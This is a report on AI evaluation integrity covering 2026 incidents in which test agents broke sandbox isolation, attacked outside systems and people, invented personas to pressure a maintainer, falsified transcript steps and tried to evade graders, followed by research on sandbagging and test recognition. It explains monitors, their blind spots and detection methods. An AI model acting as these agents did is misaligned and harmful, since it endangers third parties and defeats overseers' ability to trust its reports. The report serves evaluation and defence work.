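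In November 2026, METR judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on one task, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, along with another questionnaire and interview. Using several kinds of evidence keeps one loophole from invalidating the whole assessment, but the developer supplied much of that evidence and could edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

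METR released a broader update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, so one cheated run should distort the estimate less, but evaluators still have to decide how to score that run.

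METR also added open-ended tasks, some of which people mark. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and that METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An agent can't pass a human-marked task by tampering with an automatic grader, though it might still mislead the marker with a convincing write-up. Human marking is also slow and partly a matter of taste, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

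## What did the test incidents of 2026 show about isolation and monitoring?

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real systems or people during hacking tests. OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation, a mistake had left Anthropic's agents connected to the internet, and UK AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. No monitor built to watch the tests raised the alarm in any of the three cases.

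All three organisations had switched off the filters that stop the commercial versions of the models from hacking, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. This made the other controls more important.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control on internet access | Sandboxes with no direct connection | Environments with no connection, built by a test partner | None |
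| What happened to it | Agents broke through | A misconfiguration left the internet open | Deliberately absent |
| What first alerted the organisation | A security alert | A search of old transcripts | General security monitoring |
| Delay | 11 days | Up to about seven months | Up to three days |

### How OpenAI missed its warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified vulnerability. Each agent had its own sandbox. The weak point was an internal server, shared by the sandboxes, that fetched the software packages the agents needed to install.

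In its August technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent got a task that required online files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get internet access through the package server, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

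A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a security tool reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had identified. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that had been trained while the first message board was open.

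Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. They ran commands on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, a security alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems finally led the company to investigate. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

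The 19 July alert came 11 days after the agents got back online and 22 days after an earlier alert that responders let pass. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, although the company knew what it was looking for when it checked. An earlier alert wouldn't have helped if responders had again decided to let the run continue.

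### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

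In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR found that the models' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check.

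The agents attacked another company to evade a cheating detector that OpenAI wasn't running. According to METR, they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. The benchmark's score had no protection against the cheating they had already done.

OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. With hundreds of agents involved, some may well have been doing that. METR's account describes the main effort more convincingly, because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going.

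Many agents also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified steps, in which the record showed one command but the agent had run another. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's automated search missed several cases of tampering that the researchers found in other ways. All the falsified steps METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The preparations were visible in the transcripts, and the agents didn't seem interested in changing their written reasoning, so a careful reviewer could have spotted what they were doing.

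OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with falsified steps in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the two organisations mean different logs.

#### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so the investigation can't explain why nobody stopped the run on 27 June, which may be the most useful question for an evaluator who wants to prevent another incident.

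OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also acknowledges that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR didn't catch the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, since they come largely from the message board's contents. The findings about motive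 depend more on which excerpts the model selected and how it summarised them.

### Anthropic's missing barrier

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had identified three incidents by the next day and disclosed them on 30 July.

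Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, had supplied the environments. They should have had no internet connection, and Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that they had none. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models could reach the internet without bypassing any restrictions.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. The earliest attack took place in April. Two of the three affected companies told Anthropic they hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

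Transcript review found attacks that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but only months after they happened. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic's August account of its reforms, says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts.

#### The incident that the first scan missed

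Anthropic used AI agents to find the transcripts for its first scan, but the agents missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while gathering material for a separate METR investigation. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information.

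Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial filter selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first scan failed because it didn't include the relevant transcripts, so a more accurate reviewer wouldn't have helped. The wider search makes that mistake less likely. But finding four incidents Anthropic already knew about is only a weak test of how many unknown ones the search would miss.

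#### A monitor that accepted the model's excuse

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The live blocking monitors caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true, flagging only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

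Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help, though. In the incident with the unreleased model, the monitor raised a flag only when it could see the reasoning, because the model had written there about the harm it caused. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents.

The monitor's mistake resembles Anthropic's first reading of the incidents. In July, the company called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they thought the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded this reasoning was biased. When it showed individual outputs from the incident to other copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident.

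Anthropic also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run to test how well a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task would have worked. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that a rule stated once, at the start of a run lasting many hours, may become much less effective as the run continues.

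### UK AISI's test on the open internet

UK AISI gave its agents unrestricted internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. A sandbox protected the institute's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

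In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

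This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, but the detection involved some luck. The alert was about the anonymity network, not the fake identities or the malicious code, so an agent that deceived people over an ordinary connection might not have set it off. UK AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time. It says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

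### Tasks that agents couldn't complete

Several of the attacks began after an agent got a task that it couldn't complete in the intended way. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never received a correct answer from any model in OpenAI's evaluations. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

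The benchmark's paper estimates that 30–40% of the tasks can't be done through the specified vulnerability, but the share that no model has solved is smaller. The estimate may be too high, or some models may have passed these tasks by an unintended route. OpenAI didn't check which vulnerability the models had used.

In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error kept the exit command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of what went wrong.

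At UK AISI, faulty prompts led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going outside its limits. But other agents went outside the limits even though they had the information to solve it properly. Checking that every task is solvable would therefore remove one cause of this behaviour, but wouldn't prevent all of it. It would also make the score more accurate.

### When a breach affects the evidence

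When a sandbox fails, evaluators often rely on transcripts to learn what happened, but the failure at OpenAI also put the records at risk. The company copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents did so, but can't rule it out. Some transcripts also had gaps, partly because sandboxes had reset during the runs. METR estimates that its transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the relevant activity.

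This weakens after-the-fact detection in the runs where evaluators need it most. The records still have some use, since METR could compare messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. But if the agents had controlled both the board and the transcripts, a match between the two would have shown much less.

The incidents also showed that test runs can affect one another. Evaluators normally treat runs as independent when they calculate a score's margin of error. At OpenAI, agents in one evaluation used access keys that agents in an earlier one had left behind. At UK AISI, an agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If one agent's discovery helps later agents, their results are not independent, and the usual margin of error is too small.

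### How common are such incidents?

These cases can't show how often agents attack real systems during tests. UK AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate depended heavily on the model. Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs involved such actions, compared with one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. All the runs used the same kind of challenge, and some agents built on what others had left behind, so even the Mythos 5 figure is weak evidence of how that model would behave elsewhere.

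Anthropic's first scan found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate for the wider search would be far lower, mainly because most of those transcripts don't come from hacking tests. Neither rate measures how likely a model is to attack a real system when it has a reason and an opportunity.

The incidents are also not independent of each other. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four of Anthropic's cases came from one partner's tests, and treats them as a problem with the supply of evaluations rather than four separate model failures. That fairly describes how the agents got online, but the models behaved differently from one another once they were there. The article also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

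The number of known incidents depends on who has looked for them. Anthropic found its first three within two days of starting a search that it might not have made without OpenAI's disclosure. At least two of the companies that Claude attacked didn't know about it, so evaluators who have never searched their old transcripts can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that their agents stayed within bounds.

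## Can sandbagging be prevented or detected?

Training a sandbagging model on a few correct answers can often recover the hidden ability. Determining whether a model is sandbagging is harder. In a blind exercise at UK AISI, auditors had up to 240 hours of staff time to examine five models and classified only two of them correctly.

Nearly all the evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to fail. It shows how well the methods can work, but not how often models sandbag.

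### Why a deliberate failure is hard to see

A model sandbags by failing on purpose. No sandbox can prevent this, and the mistakes can look just like genuine ones. Cheating is easier to prevent or detect because the agent has to take an action, such as opening a file or editing a test, which evaluators can block or search for in the transcript.

A score far below chance can reveal that a model is sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to identify people who fake an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing, and has about a 0.1% chance of getting 12 or fewer. A person who scores 12 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

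Checking for scores below chance catches only crude sandbagging. A model that could score 90% but aims for 40% stays well above chance. Even crude sandbagging may not push scores below chance. When small models were told to underperform, they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. On a four-option test with evenly spread right answers, a model that always picks the first option scores 25%, the same as honest guessing, although an evaluator who looked at the answers would notice the repetition.

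### Which models have sandbagged

The 2024 paper *AI Sandbagging*, by van der Weij and colleagues, showed that models can underperform on request. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", describes one of the 2024 paper's experiments, in which the researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, although it answered correctly under ordinary instructions. This shows that the model could follow an instruction to fail selectively, but not that it would do so without being told to.

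*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes a study that gave the model a reason to fail instead of an order. The model's stated goal was to advance mathematical research, and it learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This setup is closer to the sandbagging that evaluators worry about, but the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat.

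*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar reasoning in leading models during simulated training. Given enough information about their situation, some models reasoned explicitly about holding back. They did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when the prompt stated it. The models could think of such plans but were less inclined to carry them out.

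Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) covers a publicly released model. Meta didn't find sufficient evidence of spontaneous sandbagging on its internal tests of dangerous capabilities, and putting the model under pressure didn't significantly change that. Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. Still, there is little evidence that any model has sandbagged on a real capability test without somebody setting it up to.

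Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer might also create a model with hidden abilities by accident. If the developer uses a shallow method to remove dangerous knowledge, the model may keep the knowledge but learn not to show it. Training a model to stop refusing requests can have a similar result if it removes only the open refusals. These accidents aren't strategic, so they aren't strictly sandbagging, but they mislead an evaluator in the same way.

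A developer could also hide a model's ability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen concealing its cars' high emissions.

### Training a model to show what it can do

Greenblatt and colleagues built models with a known hidden ability to measure how well further training recovers it. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password. The main tasks were programming, maths, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code.

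On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer is a single letter and gives the model little to learn from. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, including abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

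Bad demonstrations worked less well, however many there were. When the locked models were trained on solutions from the weaker Llama 7B, they outperformed Llama 7B but stayed below their own full ability. This limits the method for the most advanced tests, because people can't write good demonstrations for problems they can't solve.

Evaluators who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above average. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 point, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above it, and the model becomes more likely to repeat that approach. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden performance this way, provided the weak demonstrations they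 started with were good enough.

If all four attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, so training has no better attempt to reinforce. This problem is common with models that are weak but not sandbagging. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has about a 34% chance of at least one success in eight tries, but a model that succeeds in 0.1% has less than a 1% chance.

A model could resist reinforcement learning meant to recover its hidden ability by never trying its best. Jang and colleagues call this "exploration hacking" and built models that do it. On some coding and biology tests, reinforcement learning failed to recover these models' hidden ability, though the same procedure worked on models trained less thoroughly to resist. An evaluator who saw only that the scores weren't improving might have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

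Fine-tuning on correct examples worked even on these models, because it doesn't rely on the model's own attempts. On the biology test, ten training steps raised one model's accuracy from 80% to 98%, matching a model that wasn't sandbagging. On the coding test, recovery took about 80 to 100 steps, using a smaller model's solutions, which the researchers had filtered for quality. Jang and colleagues treat these results as a sanity check, since evaluators won't always have correct examples of the ability they are worried about.

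Both studies used models trained to imitate sandbagging. Full performance might be harder to elicit from a model with its own reasons to hold back. Taylor and colleagues warn, for instance, that such a model could perform well on any task it recognises as training and continue to underperform elsewhere.

### Tests that a model can't recognise

A model that holds back only during tests has to know when it is being tested. If tests looked exactly like ordinary use, the model would either show its ability in the test or hide it from its users as well. (Realism doesn't help against a model that underperforms on a whole subject wherever it comes up.)

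Current models are fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of this ability. Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents (guessing gives 0.5).

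Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Because models vary in how they respond to wording, they asked each model its own set of up to five questions about each transcript. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

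Some of this success may come from the mix of transcripts. Chats made up 76% of the tests but only 56% of the real interactions, so someone who called every chat a test and every agent run real would get an AUROC of about 0.60 without reading the transcripts. The researchers also found that how natural the real-use transcripts looked depended on which model had produced them. Transcripts from Claude models looked the most like real use to every model that judged them.

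Asking the question may also make a model think of an answer it wouldn't have considered otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This limit assumes that the models answer honestly, but a model that sandbags on other tests could sandbag on this one too.

#### When models mention the test

The other common measure is how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Developers report such figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. According to Li and colleagues, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models without written reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognise them.

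Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told Meta that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. The model frequently mentioned being tested on public benchmarks, but almost never on Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities. Keeping a test private may therefore make it harder to recognise as well as harder to memorise. But the two sets of tests also differ in subject and style, and the model may have recognised some of the internal ones without mentioning it.

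A model that often mentions tests isn't necessarily the best at spotting them. On Meta's measure of prompted evaluation awareness, Muse Spark scored 42.9, about the same as GPT-5.4 (43.8) and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.4). Li and colleagues found a much smaller gap between GPT-5.4 (AUROC 0.83) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.87), so the comparison depends a lot on the method.

Recognising a test affects a model's capability score only if it changes what the model does. Meta found evidence that recognition had affected Muse Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. Recognition can raise a score as well as lower it. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp and used that knowledge to look up the answers.

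#### Making tests more realistic

One way to build a realistic test is to start with a real conversation. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI method that removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. They tried replacing up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, but the original model's style still affected whether the conversation looked real.

This approach works better for testing a model's behavior than for testing its capabilities. A capability test needs tasks with checkable answers, which few real conversations contain. Tests of dangerous abilities are especially hard to disguise, because a request for help with a pathogen looks suspicious in any setting.

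Researchers with access to a model's weights can instead try to suppress its awareness of the test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that located patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test and then weakened or strengthened them. This changed how the models behaved in safety tests. This method hasn't been shown to recover hidden ability, and it could damage the ability that an evaluator is trying to measure.

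### UK AISI's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tested several detection methods in a contest between two teams of three or four people. A red team trained five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the models had been trained. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking and tic-tac-toe.

Two of the five models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three did not sandbag, and their training could not have lowered their scores by more than 5 points on any test in the game. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to see whether these would mislead the blue team.

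The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that it knew to be honest, but couldn't compare the five with one another. In phase one it had 160 hours of staff time and could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In phase two it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that it gave:

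| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

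The blue team was right only about Oak in phase one, and only about Cedar and Maple in phase two. It would have done better by calling all five models honest, which would have been right about three of them. The blue team's percentages are probably exaggerated, because it could win only by giving each sandbagger at least 90% and each honest model at most 50%.

#### Reading transcripts and changing prompts

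In an easier practice game, transcript analysis caught one of two sandbaggers and cleared all three honest models. The red team had created those sandbaggers using instructions to underperform, and one sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. In the real game, the red team trained Cedar to imitate the answers of an actual weaker model. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and said after phase one that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

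The honest models, such as Baobab and Yew, looked more suspicious than the sandbagging ones. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's transcripts thought its accuracy of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half. The blue team suspected Yew partly because it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was the same model the team was using as its trusted comparison, but padding made it look larger, so the team expected it to perform better.

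Most of the wrong predictions in phase one were based on changing the prompts. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagger's score to rise more than an honest model's. Cedar's scores improved less than Yew's. Oak's score on the hacking test rose by 8 points, so the team correctly suspected it, but honest models showed similar increases. Attempts to get the models to confess didn't work either.

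Other models deliberately built to sandbag have been easier to catch. Jang and colleagues gave an AI monitor only the final code and short justification from one of their models, and the monitor could reliably tell that model from smaller ones that were actually bad at the task. The sandbagging model's mistakes were apparently less natural than Cedar's. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag without leaving signs unless somebody trained them to, but they don't offer this as an assurance.

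#### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The blue team recorded those numbers while a model made true and false statements, sometimes playing an honest character and sometimes a dishonest one. The team trained a probe to tell the honest statements from the dishonest ones, then ran it on the model's test answers to see whether they resembled the dishonest statements.

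Probes were arguably the best method in phase one. Cedar's probe scores were clearly elevated on many tests, and analysis after the game showed that they fell when the prompt contained the password. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result.

The team had some reason not to trust the probes. They reacted to double negatives, which caused false alarms on Baobab, and one probe for Oak failed the team's own checks. Maple also looked deceptive because the team had calibrated Maple's probe on too few ordinary conversations. Overall, the probes flagged one of the two sandbaggers and two of the three honest models. After the game, the researchers trained new probes specifically on examples of sandbagging. These worked about as well and also missed Oak.

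Sandbagging is hard to detect partly because it is hard to get honest examples from a model that nobody trusts. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained to tell a sandbagger from its original model also flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models, so they were detecting the fine-tuning.

#### Adding noise to the weights

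Small random changes to a model's weights usually make it perform worse. But if a model is sandbagging, the changes may disrupt the sandbagging before they destroy the underlying ability, so its score rises for a while as the noise increases. Tice and colleagues reported this effect in 2024, and Taylor and colleagues tried a version of that method after the game.

They divided each model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. A ratio of 1.25 means that the best noisy version scored 25% higher than the original. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, compared with 1.04 on tasks where models were performing well. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018) but far too small to identify individual cases. Models that were merely told to sandbag were much easier to detect, with ratios of around 2.

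The ratio also tends to exceed 1 by luck, because it uses the best of several noisy results. To learn how large a rise is normal, an evaluator would have to run the same procedure on models that are not sandbagging. This requires access to the weights and many runs, which are expensive for long agent tasks.

Jang and colleagues had more success with noise on their own models. Moderate noise temporarily raised the score of a model that was holding back on the coding test, while its score on tasks where it wasn't holding back fell steadily. They repeated the experiment with three sets of random changes. The way they built the models may have helped, since they note that narrow fine-tuning is easy to disturb.

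#### Training on one correct answer

In phase two, the blue team fine-tuned the models on a single transcript of a stronger model, Claude, solving a task from the test. Cedar's scores rose on every test it had been sandbagging, exceeding the level it reached with the password. This convinced the team that Cedar was a sandbagger. The team ran out of time before trying the hacking test, but the researchers later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points.

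Honest models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, which is why the blue team kept suspecting it, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

The size of the improvement is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from training on the hacking test, but only 13 from the password. The blue team also kept whichever training stage scored best on the test, which makes every improvement look somewhat larger than it was.

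Training on a different task avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't show the model how to do the task the evaluator is scoring. Training on a single science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on hacking and 41 on tic-tac-toe. But the method didn't work on Oak, which was sandbagging on only one test, and the trusted model also improved on tasks it hadn't trained on. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't recover any hidden ability and mostly lowered their scores.

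Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, but should not rely on it to identify sandbaggers. That makes sense for a government that wants to know how dangerous a model could be. If a model's score rises from 30% to 70% after one demonstration, the government should plan for 70% whether the model was hiding its ability or misunderstood the task. The reason for the low score matters much more to someone deciding whether to trust the model or accuse its developer of deceiving the evaluators.

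The evidence that the training works comes from two sandbagging models, both made from Llama 3.3 70B. A password-locked ability may also be easier to recover than one that a model hides for its own reasons. But the game may have been harder than real audits in one respect. The red team trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about when to fail, and the blue team had no such reasoning to find.

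#### A later test on the same models

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested a different method on Cedar and Oak. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to make a model describe behaviours it has learned. With the adapter, the two models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models trained to have other unwanted behaviours.

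The adapter didn't describe how Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, and a single response is weak evidence. If half of all models were sandbaggers and these rates applied, a model that reported sandbagging when asked once would have about a 68% chance of being a sandbagger. It would be more informative to ask a model many times and compare its rate with those of honest models. Both sandbaggers in this experiment reported sandbagging more often than any of the other models, but two models from the same original aren't enough to tell how much the rate would vary among others.

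## How should the two approaches be combined and reported?

Evaluators should use both approaches and choose controls and checks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all moved in this direction after the incidents of summer 2026, though they have published little evidence of how well the new measures work. Readers of a published score usually can't tell which protections the evaluator used.

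### Why independence matters

If an evaluator's controls fail in 5% of runs and transcript review misses 20% of those failures, then 1% of runs (0.05 × 0.20) have a spoiled score that nobody notices, or 50 runs out of 5,000.

The 20% has to be the miss rate for runs in which the controls failed, which may be much higher than the rate for ordinary runs. For example, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox may also be able to edit its transcript. If review misses 80% of the failures, the share of unnoticed spoiled runs rises to 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, or 200 runs. To get back to 1% by improving the controls alone, the evaluator would have to cut their failure rate from 5% to 1.25%.

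A better reviewer wouldn't help much either, because it would be reading the same altered transcript. A crude network alarm that misses half of all failures, but that the agent can't touch, would leave only 2.5% of runs unnoticed. (This assumes that every failure damages the transcript. If fewer than half do, the reviewer catches more than the alarm.)

Both layers can also fail without tampering. An evaluator who wrongly believes a sandbox is sealed has less reason to review its transcripts, so the same mistake can weaken both layers.

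### Tests that leave evidence

Agents may alter records they can reach, so evaluators should keep some records out of their reach. Angulo and colleagues recommend logging traffic at the edge of the network and checking after each run that the isolation held. They treat these records separately from transcripts, because a system that has escaped can't be trusted to report its own escape.

Strict network limits make such logs much easier to interpret. Anthropic now asks its outside partners to run hacking tests without internet access by default, with a connection only to the model's own API. Any other successful connection then means something has gone wrong. When an agent has open internet access, as in UK AISI's July test, a monitor has to separate harmful traffic from ordinary downloads.

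Evaluators can also mark the answers to reveal retrieval, as Angulo and colleagues suggest. For example, if the correct answer is 4,812, the evaluator could leave an answer key in the sandbox that gives 4,821. An agent that submits 4,821 has almost certainly copied it, and gets no credit. But this won't catch an agent that finds an unmarked copy elsewhere or checks the answer before using it.

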